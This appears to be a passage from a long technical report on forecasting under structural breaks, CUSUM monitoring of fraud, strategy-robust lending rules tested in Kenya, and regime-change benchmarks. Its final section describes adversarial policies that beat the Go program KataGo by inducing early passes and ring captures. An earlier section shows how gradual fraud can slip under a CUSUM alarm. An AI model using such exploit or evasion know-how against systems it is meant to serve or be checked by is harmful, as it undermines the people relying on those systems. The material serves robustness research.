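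They compared this monitoring strategy with robust methods, such as rolling windows and averages over many windows, which always give less weight to old data. In simulations and on many British and American economic series, monitoring brought only small improvements. No method was best everywhere, but they preferred the robust methods. Averaging over windows did best in some cases and lost little accuracy when there was no break.

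The worked example in the previous section helps explain this result. In that example, a shift made the old model's forecasts too low by one standard deviation of the noise. A CUSUM of the forecast errors with h = 5 detects such a shift after about ten periods. By then, a rolling window of 20 observations has already lost half its bias without needing an alarm. A forecaster who waits for the alarm still has little data from the new regime.

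Even a break that really happened may not be worth modelling. Boot and Pick (2017), in *A near optimal test for structural breaks when forecasting under square error*, compare forecasts based on all the data with forecasts based only on data since the break. The full sample is biased, but the shorter one gives less precise estimates. For a forecast that is simply an average of past values, using all T observations is at least as accurate if

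$$T\,\tau(1-\tau)\,\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2} \le 1$$

where τ is the fraction of the sample before the break, δ is the shift and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With 100 observations and a break 20 periods before the end, the forecaster should ignore any shift smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation.

That assumes the date of the break is known. A forecaster who has to estimate it may include data from the old regime or leave out data from the new one. Boot and Pick find that the smallest break worth modelling can then be up to three times as large, which would be three-quarters of a standard deviation in this example. Changes in several coefficients can also cancel out, in which case the forecast needs no correction.

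Their test therefore measures whether a break is large enough to matter for the forecast. When the date of the break is known, the test's 5% threshold is 7.00, compared with 3.84 for a test of whether any break occurred. They applied their method for unknown dates to a large public collection of American economic and financial series. Andrews's test found two to three times as many breaks as theirs did. Modelling only the breaks that mattered for forecasting gave substantially more accurate forecasts than modelling all those found by Andrews's test. This may help explain why Stock and Watson found widespread instability but little benefit from adaptive models.

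These results concern squared forecast errors in economic data that nobody was trying to manipulate. A rise in fraud may be too small to justify refitting a model but can still justify an investigation if it is the start of a larger attack.

### The ADIA Lab challenges

ADIA Lab, a research institution in Abu Dhabi, has run public contests in break detection with the competition platform CrunchDAO. According to CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* (2025), entrants in the 2025 contest received complete artificial series, each with about 1,000 to 5,000 values and a marked boundary. They had to score, between 0 and 1, how likely it was that the process had changed there. They could train on 10,000 labelled series, and the organisers ranked entries by AUC on new ones.

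CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Open Benchmark Challenge* records final scores from 89.85% for second place to 86.72% for tenth. The second-placed program therefore gave a randomly chosen series with a break a higher score than a randomly chosen series without one about nine times in ten. This is a good result given that the breaks included changes in spread and in dependence between values as well as in averages. But as in the Chow test, the date of the possible break was known and there was plenty of data on both sides of it.

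In CrunchDAO's *ADIA Lab Structural Break Challenge* (2026), entrants had to detect breaks live. Each series began with 1,000 to 5,000 values containing no break, followed by 10 to 1,000 values that arrived one at a time. Half of the series broke at an unknown point in this later part. After every value, the program had to update its score for whether a break had already happened. The data included both real and artificial series.

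The organisers chose a measure called time-stratified AUC. At each time step t, it computes an AUC, A_t, from the scores of the b_t series that have already broken and the u_t series that haven't. The final score is a weighted average over the steps:

$$\frac{\sum_t b_t\,u_t\,A_t}{\sum_t b_t\,u_t}$$

Steps with many series of both kinds therefore count most. The measure compares series only within a step, so a program gains nothing by raising every score as time passes. Slow detection lowers the result, since a series counts as broken from the moment of the break. But the measure doesn't require a program to choose an alarm threshold, so it gives neither a false alarm rate nor a detection delay in periods.

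Breaks were also far more common in both contests than they are in most deployments. Suppose a detector flags 90% of series with a break and 10% of those without. If half of all series have a break, 90% of its alarms are correct. If one series in a hundred has a break, 8% of its alarms are correct, although the AUC is the same. *ASRI* (2026), a study of a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, found a similar gap on real data. The index predicted crises with an AUC of 0.866, but the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly the share of correct alarms averaged over all thresholds, was 0.298.

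Detectors trained on artificial series may also learn how the organisers made them. *Structural Break Detection*, which describes the entry that came seventh in the 2025 competition, reports that the model's most important input was the dispersion of the whole series, which doesn't compare the data before and after the possible break. This input at one stage accounted for 42% of total importance, which fell to about 24% when other inputs were added. A break can itself increase dispersion, so the input may be legitimate. But the model may also have used it to identify types of artificial series that happened to break more often.

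Jiang, Langham-Lopez and colleagues warn in *EvoTS-Agent* (2026) that detectors that do well on artificial data may do much worse on real financial data, and that no single method works best everywhere. They built an AI agent that tries different detectors on each dataset and keeps improving the most successful one. It outperformed other AI agents on four benchmarks. But it needs examples with known break dates to compare the detectors, and a lender facing a new kind of fraud doesn't have such examples.

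The contests leave out other difficulties too. The history is guaranteed to contain no breaks, each series has at most one, every value arrives as soon as it occurs, and nobody changes their behaviour to avoid detection.

### Late outcomes, gradual change and hidden attacks

A lender may have to wait a year to learn whether a loan defaults. If it monitors the one-year default rate of each month's new loans, a CUSUM that needs eight monthly readings raises its alarm about 20 months after the break. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month has by then approved about 20,000 with the old model. Looking at unfinished loans can mislead, because a default may be final after a few months while a repayment is final only at the end, so the lender has to compare groups of loans at the same age.

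Applications arrive without delay, so the lender can monitor their features instead. This reveals covariate shift, but it can miss concept shift. It also raises alarms about harmless changes in the mix of applicants. Missed first payments come sooner than defaults and are closer to the outcome than application features are, but they reveal only the problems that show up early.

Gradual change is hard to detect because each step is small compared with the noise. In the table, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 74 periods to detect at h = 4, and a false alarm comes every 168 periods even when nothing has shifted. A smaller k would help, but h would have to be larger to keep false alarms as rare.

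A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a gradual change. Suppose it compares each reading with the average of the previous 20, and the true level rises by 0.02 standard deviations per period. On average, each reading is then only about 0.2 standard deviations above its baseline, however long the rise continues. After 100 periods, the level has risen by two standard deviations. A lender can detect this rise by also comparing new data with a fixed period in the past.

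An adversary can sometimes steal more in total by attacking gradually, though it takes less each month. Suppose a lender's monthly fraud losses have a standard deviation of $100,000, and it monitors them with k = 0.5 and h = 5. A fraud ring that steals an extra $100,000 a month sets off the alarm after about ten months, having taken roughly $1 million. A ring that steals $25,000 a month goes undetected for 139 months on average and takes about $3.5 million.

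A ring that could also see the running total could stop whenever it came close to the threshold. Even then, the CUSUM limits the damage. As long as there is no alarm, the readings over any n periods satisfy

$$\sum z(t) \le kn + h$$

because S is always at least as large as the sum of z − k over those periods. In a year without an alarm, recorded losses can therefore exceed their normal level by at most 11 standard deviations, or $1.1 million. This limit holds whatever the ring does, but only for losses that the lender records as fraud. If it mistakes the stolen loans for ordinary defaults, they never enter the total.

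## Simulations of learned models in a new regime

Once an alarm goes off, a lender needs a model that works in the new regime. Most of the models discussed so far are simple equations with a few coefficients. Neural networks can learn far more complicated relationships, so a network trained on enough data might learn how behaviour depends on policy and escape the Lucas critique.

In a simulation, researchers write the process themselves, so they can train a network under one policy, change the policy, and compare the network's predictions with the right answers. Real history is a poor test of how learned models perform in a new regime, because nobody knows the true process or what would have happened under another policy.

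### Economies with a known process

*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) introduced DSGE-Gym, a set of simulated economies for such tests. Each is a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a structural model in which households and firms plan ahead while random shocks hit the economy. The real-business-cycle version has 11 variables (such as output, consumption and hours worked) and two kinds of shock (to productivity and government spending).

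Xu trained five kinds of model on 5,000 periods with ordinary shocks and a single policy. Each model had to predict the next period's variables from recent data and the coming shocks. Real forecasters don't know the coming shocks, but Xu supplied them so that any error would reflect what the model had failed to learn. On new data from the same regime, the errors were only about 0.004 to 0.08 of each variable's standard deviation in the training data.

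Xu then made the shocks five times as large (5σ). In a separate test, Xu raised average government spending by a quarter and made changes in spending last longer. Xu repeated both tests after training the same models on wider simulated data, which included large shocks and several policies.

| Model | 5σ shocks, ordinary training | 5σ shocks, wider training | New policy, ordinary training | New policy, wider training |
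|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 0.39 | 1.18 | 0.06 |
| LSTM (an older network for sequences) | 3.44 | 1.40 | 2.78 | 0.11 |
| Transformer (the type behind large language models) | 3.82 | 1.50 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| NextLat (a Transformer that also learns to predict its own next internal state) | 3.31 | 2.00 | 2.39 | 0.28 |

With ordinary training, the Transformer learned little that helped it predict under large shocks. Shocks five times as large make the variables swing about five times as widely, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 5. The Transformer's error of 3.82 is not much better.

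The linear model did best in most of these tests, probably because this economy is close to linear, so a straight-line extrapolation is nearly right. In three more complex economies, its error under 5σ shocks was between 0.62 and 1.97, well below the Transformer's. Xu tuned all the models only modestly, so the results do not show that a Transformer must fail this badly.

### Why some new policies do little damage

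A new policy did not always cause large errors. The table gives the Transformer's errors under a new policy in all eight economies.

| Economy | Policy change | Ordinary training | Wider training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real business cycle | Higher, more persistent government spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Job search | More generous unemployment benefits | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Climate | Tighter limits on emissions | 6.91 | 0.31 |
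| Firm entry | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| New Keynesian (prices are costly to change) | Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two types of household | Taxes react more strongly to debt and spending | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Two countries | Central banks start reacting to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| European Central Bank model, 230 variables | Central bank reacts more strongly to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

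The new policy moves the first four economies to states that their training data did not contain. In the real-business-cycle model, government spending has a standard deviation of about 2.3% around its average under the old policy. The new policy raises that average by 25%, or almost ten standard deviations. In the firm-entry economy, the number of firms rises from about 8.7 to 12.4.

The other policies mostly change how far the economy moves around its usual average. For example, inflation stays closer to its target when a central bank reacts more strongly to it. The relationships between variables still change, but the variables stay within the range of the network's training data, and a wrong coefficient causes less error when the variable it multiplies hardly moves. Clements and Hendry found the same contrast in simpler models, where shifts in averages cause large forecast errors but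 changes in slopes often do not.

A small error does not show that a network has learned the effects of policy. In the New Keynesian economy, the Transformer's error of 0.19 is still more than twice the errors reported for the old regime.

### What the wider training data contain

The wider training data also have 5,000 periods, of which 3,000 have shocks one to five times the usual size and 2,000 come from four other policies, including the one used in the test. The fall in the Transformer's error from 2.91 to 0.30 therefore shows that it can learn a regime from simulated examples of that regime, but not that it can work out the effects of a policy it has never seen.

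Xu acknowledges this and proposes a stricter test, which would leave one policy out of the training data and then test the network on it, but Xu did not run that test. Xu also did not compare the DSGE data with equally varied data from a generator without economic theory, so the benefit may come more from the variety of the data than from the theory behind them.

Wider training also made the sequence models less accurate in ordinary conditions, since they had to cover more situations with the same amount of data. It raised the Transformer's error under 5σ shocks from 4.40 to 6.52 in the climate economy and from 3.93 to 5.21 in the firm-entry economy. These economies contain slow-moving quantities, such as the stock of carbon, which moved the wider training data far from the test conditions.

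Using economic theory without wider data did not solve the problem. A linear approximation of the true real-business-cycle model had an error of about 0.80 under 5σ shocks, twice that of the simple neural network. Xu also penalised the simple network for breaking rules that hold within each period, such as output equalling the sum of its uses. This did not help, because those rules do not determine how people plan ahead.

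In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, Chib and Tan (2025) applied a similar idea to real data. They fitted a DSGE model to American data from 1947 to 1959 and used it to simulate 10 million quarters. They then trained small Transformers on batches that were 90% simulated and 10% real, with the real data covering 1960 to 2017. For each of seven variables, such as inflation and output growth, a Transformer predicted which of ten ranges the next quarter's value would fall in.

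Chib and Tan tested the Transformers on the 31 quarters up to mid-2025, which included the pandemic and the inflation that followed. Most wrong predictions were off by one range, and the predictions were best for inflation, interest rates and hours worked. But these variables change slowly, so predicting no change would also often be right or nearly right. They chose not to compare their forecasts with those of standard models, so their results do not show whether the simulated data helped.

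### A Transformer that knows the parameters

Unlike Xu's networks, the Transformer in Gupta and Imas's *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?* received the policy rule as an input. They trained it on simulated data from a New Keynesian model and tested it on parameter values it had not seen. From the parameters and the random shocks, it predicted inflation, the interest rate and the output gap (the difference between actual and normal output) over 50 periods. Its predictions were very close to the true values except at the most extreme peaks and falls.

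They then simulated single shocks, such as an unexpected change in interest rates, and followed the effects over time. The Transformer usually predicted the right direction at first and roughly the right size in the long run. In between, its predictions oscillated too much, overshot and sometimes had the wrong sign. A central bank that relied on these predictions might correctly expect a rate rise to lower inflation but be wrong about when.

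A linear model based on past values had about ten times the Transformer's mean squared error. This comparison favoured the Transformer, which was given the parameters and the shocks. Some of the linear model's error was unavoidable, because nobody can predict a truly random shock from past data. After readers commented on the design, Gupta and Imas acknowledged that the Transformer had this extra information and that their New Keynesian model was linearised, which standard linear methods already fit well.

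In a follow-up, Gupta and Imas gave a new Transformer only the observed variables. Its error was substantially lower than that of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from noisy data. This is better evidence that a Transformer can learn an economy's behaviour from observations, but Gupta and Imas do not assume the result will carry over to other economic models or to complete changes of regime.

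### Adapting to a break without retraining

A trained network can also adapt after a break without any change to its weights, by picking up the new pattern from examples in its input. This is called in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Transformers can do this when the pattern changes partway through the input. Each input was a sequence of 30 pairs of x and y, with one linear rule linking x to y before the break and another after it. The break came at a random point between the 10th and 20th pairs in training, and always at the 12th in the test.

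If the date of the break is unknown, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average over all possible dates:

$$\hat{y}_t = \sum_k \alpha_k(t)\, m_k(t)$$

Here m_k(t) is the forecast that uses only data since date k, and α_k(t) is the probability that the break happened at k, given the data so far. If two dates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and give forecasts of 10 and 20, the weighted average is 13. Dudley and colleagues proved that a Transformer can approximate this average as closely as desired. Their trained Transformers also tracked it closely across 5,000 test sequences.

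Even forecasts that are the best possible on average cannot avoid a delay in detecting a break. At the break, the Transformers' errors jumped to almost ten times those of a forecaster with no data on the new rule, and they took several more observations to recover. A Transformer that was given the date in advance stopped using the old rule in time, though it still had to learn the new one. A third version, which was told of the break one step late, made a single very bad forecast and then caught up. The Transformers that weren't given the date were also less accurate before the break, because their forecasts already allowed for a possible break.

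In another test, the new rule was nearly the reverse of the old one. The Transformer that was given the date learned to use the old data with the sign reversed instead of discarding them. But in all these experiments, the training data contained the same kind of break as the test, one sudden change between linear rules within known limits. The experiments did not test whether a Transformer would adapt as well to an unfamiliar kind of break.

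The same researchers also used existing pretrained models to forecast real case numbers around changes in government policy, using Thai disease records from 1980 to 2021. Adding each observation's distance from the date of the policy change as an input reduced the error by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. The advantage faded as data from the new regime accumulated. Every version of the model also received an indicator of whether the policy would probably raise or lower case numbers, which a forecaster may not know.

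For financial data, the researchers added the time between each data point and the nearest Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement. This lowered the average error in predicting the next day's value of both the Fed's main interest rate and the S&P 500 share index, though the paper's abstract describes the task as forecasting volatility. Both applications depend on knowing when a change may come, and a fraud ring gives no notice before it switches methods.

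### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Their training data may include many breaks, but they still handled regime changes badly in several tests in 2026.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three of these models on motorway speeds in California. For forecasts one hour ahead in the San Francisco Bay Area, the average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but about 11 during transitions between free-flowing and congested traffic. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true speed 90% of the time, but during transitions the ranges contained it only 55% to 72% of the time.

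At the start of the morning rush, traffic may keep moving at 65 miles per hour or slow to 15. The models' ranges failed because they were centred on speeds of about 30 to 45, which rarely last. Widening the ranges after recent misses raised the worst model's coverage by only about one percentage point. Mixing in speeds that had followed similar conditions in the past raised that model's coverage from 55% to 71%, but made its ranges much wider.

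Wang and colleagues identified transitions using the traffic that followed, so even a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges could contain the true speed less than 90% of the time in those periods. A simple lookup of past speeds is a fairer comparison, and its ranges contained the true speed in about 82% of transitions. In Los Angeles, however, its average error was 12.9 miles per hour overall, compared with about 6 for the pretrained models. Congestion returns almost every day, so these failures occurred during a familiar kind of change.

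In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) simulated the same series with and without a break, a comparison that traffic data do not provide. They generated monthly series of 144 observations, then copied each one and added a single level shift of three standard deviations to the copy. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions.

- A seasonal no-change forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, suffered only if the shift came in the last year before the forecast.
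- Exponential smoothing, which used the whole history, lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six months old. It handled a shift exactly six months old far better than the other methods did.
- A small neural network that saw only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older shifts, but a shift within those months caused large errors.

The results show how the amount of history a method uses affects its recovery. The network was small, so a large pretrained model might perform differently. The researchers work for Nixtla, which develops the software they used to generate the data.

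They also found that simulated training data can fail by leaving out an important pattern. Networks trained on simulated series forecast real hourly data badly because few of the simulated series had a daily cycle. Adding such cycles cut the errors by 43% to 63%, though the networks still did worse than the seasonal no-change forecast. The researchers could add the missing pattern because they could see it in the real data, but no such data exist for a regime that has not happened yet.

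### Predicting actions that history does not contain

A policymaker would want to know what happens after an action that does not appear in the past data, and two benchmarks test how well pretrained models predict this. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) contains 37,665 tasks built from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. In each task, the history contains events that change some inputs, and the model has to forecast the effect of one more event, which either repeats an earlier one or moves the inputs beyond their past range.

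Skill here is the percentage improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. The models' skill ranged from 48% to 85% on repeated events but fell to between −7% and 50% on new ones. Large language models, which received the numbers as text, had the highest overall skill, with 72.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 70% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best specialised time-series models scored 61% to 65%. Forecasts of new events improved when the histories contained more events.

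The models lost much of their skill even though these tasks are easier than the problem Lucas described. The relationship between inputs and outcome stays fixed, always runs in one direction, and can be learned from the history. Only the size of the input is new, and nobody changes their plans because of it.

*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models on 88,476 series, in which either a treatment went beyond its past range or a kind of treatment appeared that was not in the history. Errors were higher than in familiar conditions in 52 of 54 comparisons. They were about 24 to 57 times as high for simulated cancer patients who started treatment after a history without any. The models' predictions of whether the outcome would rise or fall were often close to chance.

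A patient's own untreated history contains no information about how that patient responds to treatment, so a model can learn the effect only from other patients or medical theory. Pan and colleagues suggest giving models examples of other series in which the same treatment occurred, or a written description of its expected effect.

### Time to recovery

Most benchmarks average the error over a whole test period, which can hide a short but serious failure after a break. Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose measuring the time to recovery instead:

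$$\mathrm{TTR} = \min\{k \ge 1 : E(t_I + k) \le E_{\text{baseline}}\}$$

Time to recovery is the number of periods from the break until the model's forecast error first returns to its average over a stable period before the break. The break happens at time t_I, E is the forecast error at a given time, and E_baseline is the pre-break average. Dai and colleagues propose this measure but do not use it to compare models.

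When applied to a single series, the formula can indicate a recovery that has not happened. Suppose a break leaves a model's forecasts permanently too low by one standard deviation of the noise. In any period, there is a 48% chance that the noise cancels enough of the bias to bring the squared error down to its old average. By the formula, the model then recovers after about two periods on average, although it has not improved. An unbiased model would take about one and a half. Dudley and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging the errors over many series with the same break.

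The measure also compares each model only with its own past, so a model that was always inaccurate may score well. For example, the intercept correction described earlier recovers after one bad forecast, but its average squared error in quiet times is twice the old model's. If the new regime is noisier, even the best possible model may never return to its old average error. A lender would also need to know the total loss during the recovery, since one period of very large errors can cost more than ten periods of small ones.

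### Whether structure can be learned

Gupta and Imas conclude that economists should increasingly see structure as "something which can be learned, rather than assumed". Whether a network can learn it depends on the training data. In Marcellino and Salmon's example, a new policy rule cuts the correct coefficient from 0.4 to 0.1. A network could learn to predict that fall if it were trained on simulated economies with many policy rules, but not if it were trained only under the old rule.

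But those simulated economies assume that people understand the policy rule. Suppose that people instead expect policy to stay as it is, and respond to that expectation with strength 0.4. The data under the old rule look exactly the same, with a coefficient of 0.4, but under the new rule the coefficient stays at 0.4 instead of falling to 0.1. Two networks, one trained on each simulator, would fit all past data equally well but make different predictions for the new rule, because each learns the structure that its simulator's author assumed.

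Xu acknowledges that simulated data can lead to confident but wrong conclusions if the real economy differs from the model. Past data offer little protection against this, because the simulator matters most in conditions that have not yet occurred. The danger is practical, because the forward-looking models Estrella and Fuhrer tested were less stable than the reduced-form model.

*Economists are becoming scaling-pilled*, a reply to Gupta and Imas, makes a related objection. It calls their result a "proof of capacity". The result shows that a Transformer can learn a New Keynesian economy from unlimited samples, but economists cannot sample real regime changes at will, and there has been only one Great Recession and one COVID shock. The reply proposes using language models, which can read about a coming change before it affects the data.

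This could help with a problem that a larger network cannot solve. Suppose the next value F depends on the history X and on an intervention U, such as a policy decision. For any forecast f that uses only the history,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(F(X,U) - f(X))^2\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(F(X,U) \mid X)\big]$$

For example, a given history might be equally likely to lead to a policy that raises inflation by two points or to one that leaves it unchanged. The best forecast is then a rise of one point, with a mean squared error of 1, however large the network. Dai and colleagues use a bound of this kind to argue that forecasting systems need information about interventions as well as past values. A news report that revealed the decision would remove this source of error if the forecaster also knew the decision's effect.

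The reply suggests that in February 2020 a language model could have reasoned from news of the virus to lockdowns, stimulus and inflation. Its author wrote this example after the inflation had happened, so it illustrates the claim but doesn't test it. Inflation forecasts that language models made in real time are better evidence.

A lender could train its fraud model on many simulated attacks, much as Xu trained networks on many policies. This should help against attacks similar to the simulated ones. But a fraud ring gains by finding a method the simulator leaves out, and a simulator can also wrongly predict how ordinary applicants respond. Testing the simulator's assumptions requires data on how real people behave.

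## Experiments with people and opponents who respond

A lender that wants to anticipate gaming needs to know how much people will change their behaviour for a given reward. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured this in Kenya, where phone apps grant small loans based on how applicants use their phones. Around the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. One fraudster had already used 30 SIM cards to study the decisions of an African lender of this kind for months, then taken $30,000 in a single day and vanished.

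### A phone app with random rewards

The researchers built an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. In Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners installed it. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app paid weekly rewards instead.

- In control weeks, the reward did not depend on how people used their phones.
- Under a simple rule, people gained or lost a random amount each time they did one randomly chosen thing. For example, they might earn 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call.
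- Under a complex rule, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed from their phone use that they had, say, a high income.

The control weeks and simple rules supplied the data for estimating how people respond. The complex rules came last and tested whether those estimates led to better decisions.

### The cost of changing each behaviour

The model has the form described earlier for linear rules, in which people change a feature in proportion to the weight on it. For person i, behaviour k and week t,

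$$x_{ikt} = \bar{x}_{ik} + \gamma_i\,\frac{\beta_k}{c_k} + \varepsilon_{ikt}$$

where x̄ is the person's usual level, β_k is the reward per action, c_k is the cost of changing the behaviour, γ_i is the person's skill at gaming, and ε is ordinary weekly variation. The researchers took x̄ from the control weeks, then looked for the costs that best explained how behaviour changed under the simple rules. Because they assigned the rewards at random, other differences between people should not bias the estimates.

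The last column of the table is 1/c_k, the response of a person with a skill of 1.

| Behaviour | Estimated cost | Extra actions a week for one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
| Receiving a text | 0.037 | 27 |
| Making a call | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Calling or hearing from someone not in the phone's contacts | 1.93 | 0.5 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

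The number of texts people sent was easy to change, while the average length of their calls hardly responded to rewards. Some individual estimates are imprecise. In a direct regression, for example, a reward of one cent per text produced about 25 extra texts a week, with a standard error of 16. Together, though, the results clearly showed that people changed the behaviours that earned them money.

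People also differed in skill. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. As in Frankel and Kartik's example, this variation makes gaming hard to correct for.

In the model, doubling a reward doubles the response. This was roughly true, although people responded less to penalties than to rewards. The model also leaves out side effects. When the app rewarded missed incoming calls, people sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call them. The researchers could not estimate most of these side effects precisely.

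### Standard and strategy-robust rules

The standard rules came from LASSO, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights and drops weak features. The strategy-robust estimator fits the behaviour that the model predicts after people learn the rule:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\gamma_i}\Big[\Big(y_i - \alpha - \sum_k \beta_k\Big(\bar{x}_{ik} + \gamma_i\frac{\beta_k}{c_k}\Big)\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_k |\beta_k|$$

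Here y_i is the payment the researchers wanted to make, given the person's true income or other characteristic, and α is a fixed payment. The last term is the LASSO penalty. The estimator averages over possible values of γ_i because a designer cannot observe a new applicant's skill. Each weight appears twice, since it affects both the payment and the behaviour.

Both kinds of rule used at most three behaviours. To predict income, LASSO added 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The cost estimates imply that a person with a skill of 1 who knew this rule would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

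The researchers randomly assigned people to a target characteristic, a type of rule, and either a hidden or a disclosed version of that rule. People who saw the rule also got a calculator that showed what they would earn. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared difference between actual and intended payments) across all targets. The results for rules in use cover 1,344 person-weeks with hidden rules and 2,544 with disclosed ones.

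| Condition | LASSO | Strategy-robust |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Model's prediction for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |
| In use, hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| In use, disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard LASSO rules raised their error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The disclosed strategy-robust rules had an error 9.3% above the same $3.78 baseline and about 11% above their own error when hidden. The difference in error between the two kinds of disclosed rules was statistically significant across all targets (p = 0.021), but not for income alone.

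LASSO would have done better in a test on the control weeks, but it did worse once people knew the rules. When the rules were hidden, people mostly guessed wrong, and only 38% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75% when the rules were disclosed.

Phone use was a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation. Using it reduces the typical error by only about 1.5% compared with paying everyone the same amount, so even slight gaming can make a rule worse than having no rule.

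### Rough estimates and retraining

The model predicted the error of the disclosed strategy-robust rules well but greatly overestimated the error of the standard ones. In their online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) suggest that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, even if it cannot predict exactly how much gaming would occur. Precise cost estimates may therefore be unnecessary.

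They also asked 171 people, including 13 experts, to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. But in simulations of the income rule, the guesses provided about four-fifths of the improvement that the measured costs did, though they provided none for a rule predicting intelligence test scores.

The researchers used their cost estimates to simulate a lender that keeps retraining a standard rule. After about four rounds, the retrained rule did nearly as well as the strategy-robust rule, but then it got worse. The income rule deteriorated only slightly, while the intelligence rule eventually did worse than it had before any retraining.

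### Limits of the Kenyan experiment

Each challenge lasted a week, and the whole test of complex rules took about two months, so people had little time to share tricks or write software to place calls. Average payouts under disclosed rules were below $4, close to the $4.80 of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time. The stakes were therefore realistic for one small borrower but far too low to attract the man with 30 SIM cards. Someone who automates texting also has a different cost per text than the people in the experiment did.

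The rules were linear and short enough to read on a phone. Applicants would find a lender's model with hundreds of interacting features harder to understand, but the lender would also have more trouble predicting how they would respond. The experiment also could not test whether incentives lead to real improvement, because making more calls does not raise anyone's income.

The choice of targets may also have exaggerated the benefit. Björkegren and colleagues favoured targets for which the two methods gave sufficiently different rules, a criterion missing from their registered plan. They acknowledge that such targets tend to be more sensitive to gaming. They also lost a week of data to a server failure and corrected mistakes in the estimator along the way. These corrections probably mattered little, since the median strategy-robust rule they used achieved 90% of the improvement predicted for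 the final version.

### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

Experiments with the board game Go used a much more determined opponent, which could practise against a fixed copy of the model. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The model was KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, which learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human.

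Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a neural network solely to beat KataGo. It began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. The attacker could not see KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, and it used this to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves.

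The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the scoring rules. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. The researchers then wrote a rule that prevented these early passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

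A new attacker, trained against the patched program, found a different weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead in steps called visits. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo plays well beyond the level of the best humans, but it lost 97% of 1,000 games to the attacker. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

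Human amateurs could easily beat this attacker, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudged. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

People could also copy the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from game records and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the same method against several leading programs. Finding the weakness took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, but anyone who had seen the games could exploit it with almost no effort.

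### Retrained programs and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions that contained such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. After further training against the new version, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They trained KataGo over nine rounds, in which it learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it again. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which builds up its representation of the board from small patches. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

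| Program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring, after more training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New version of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
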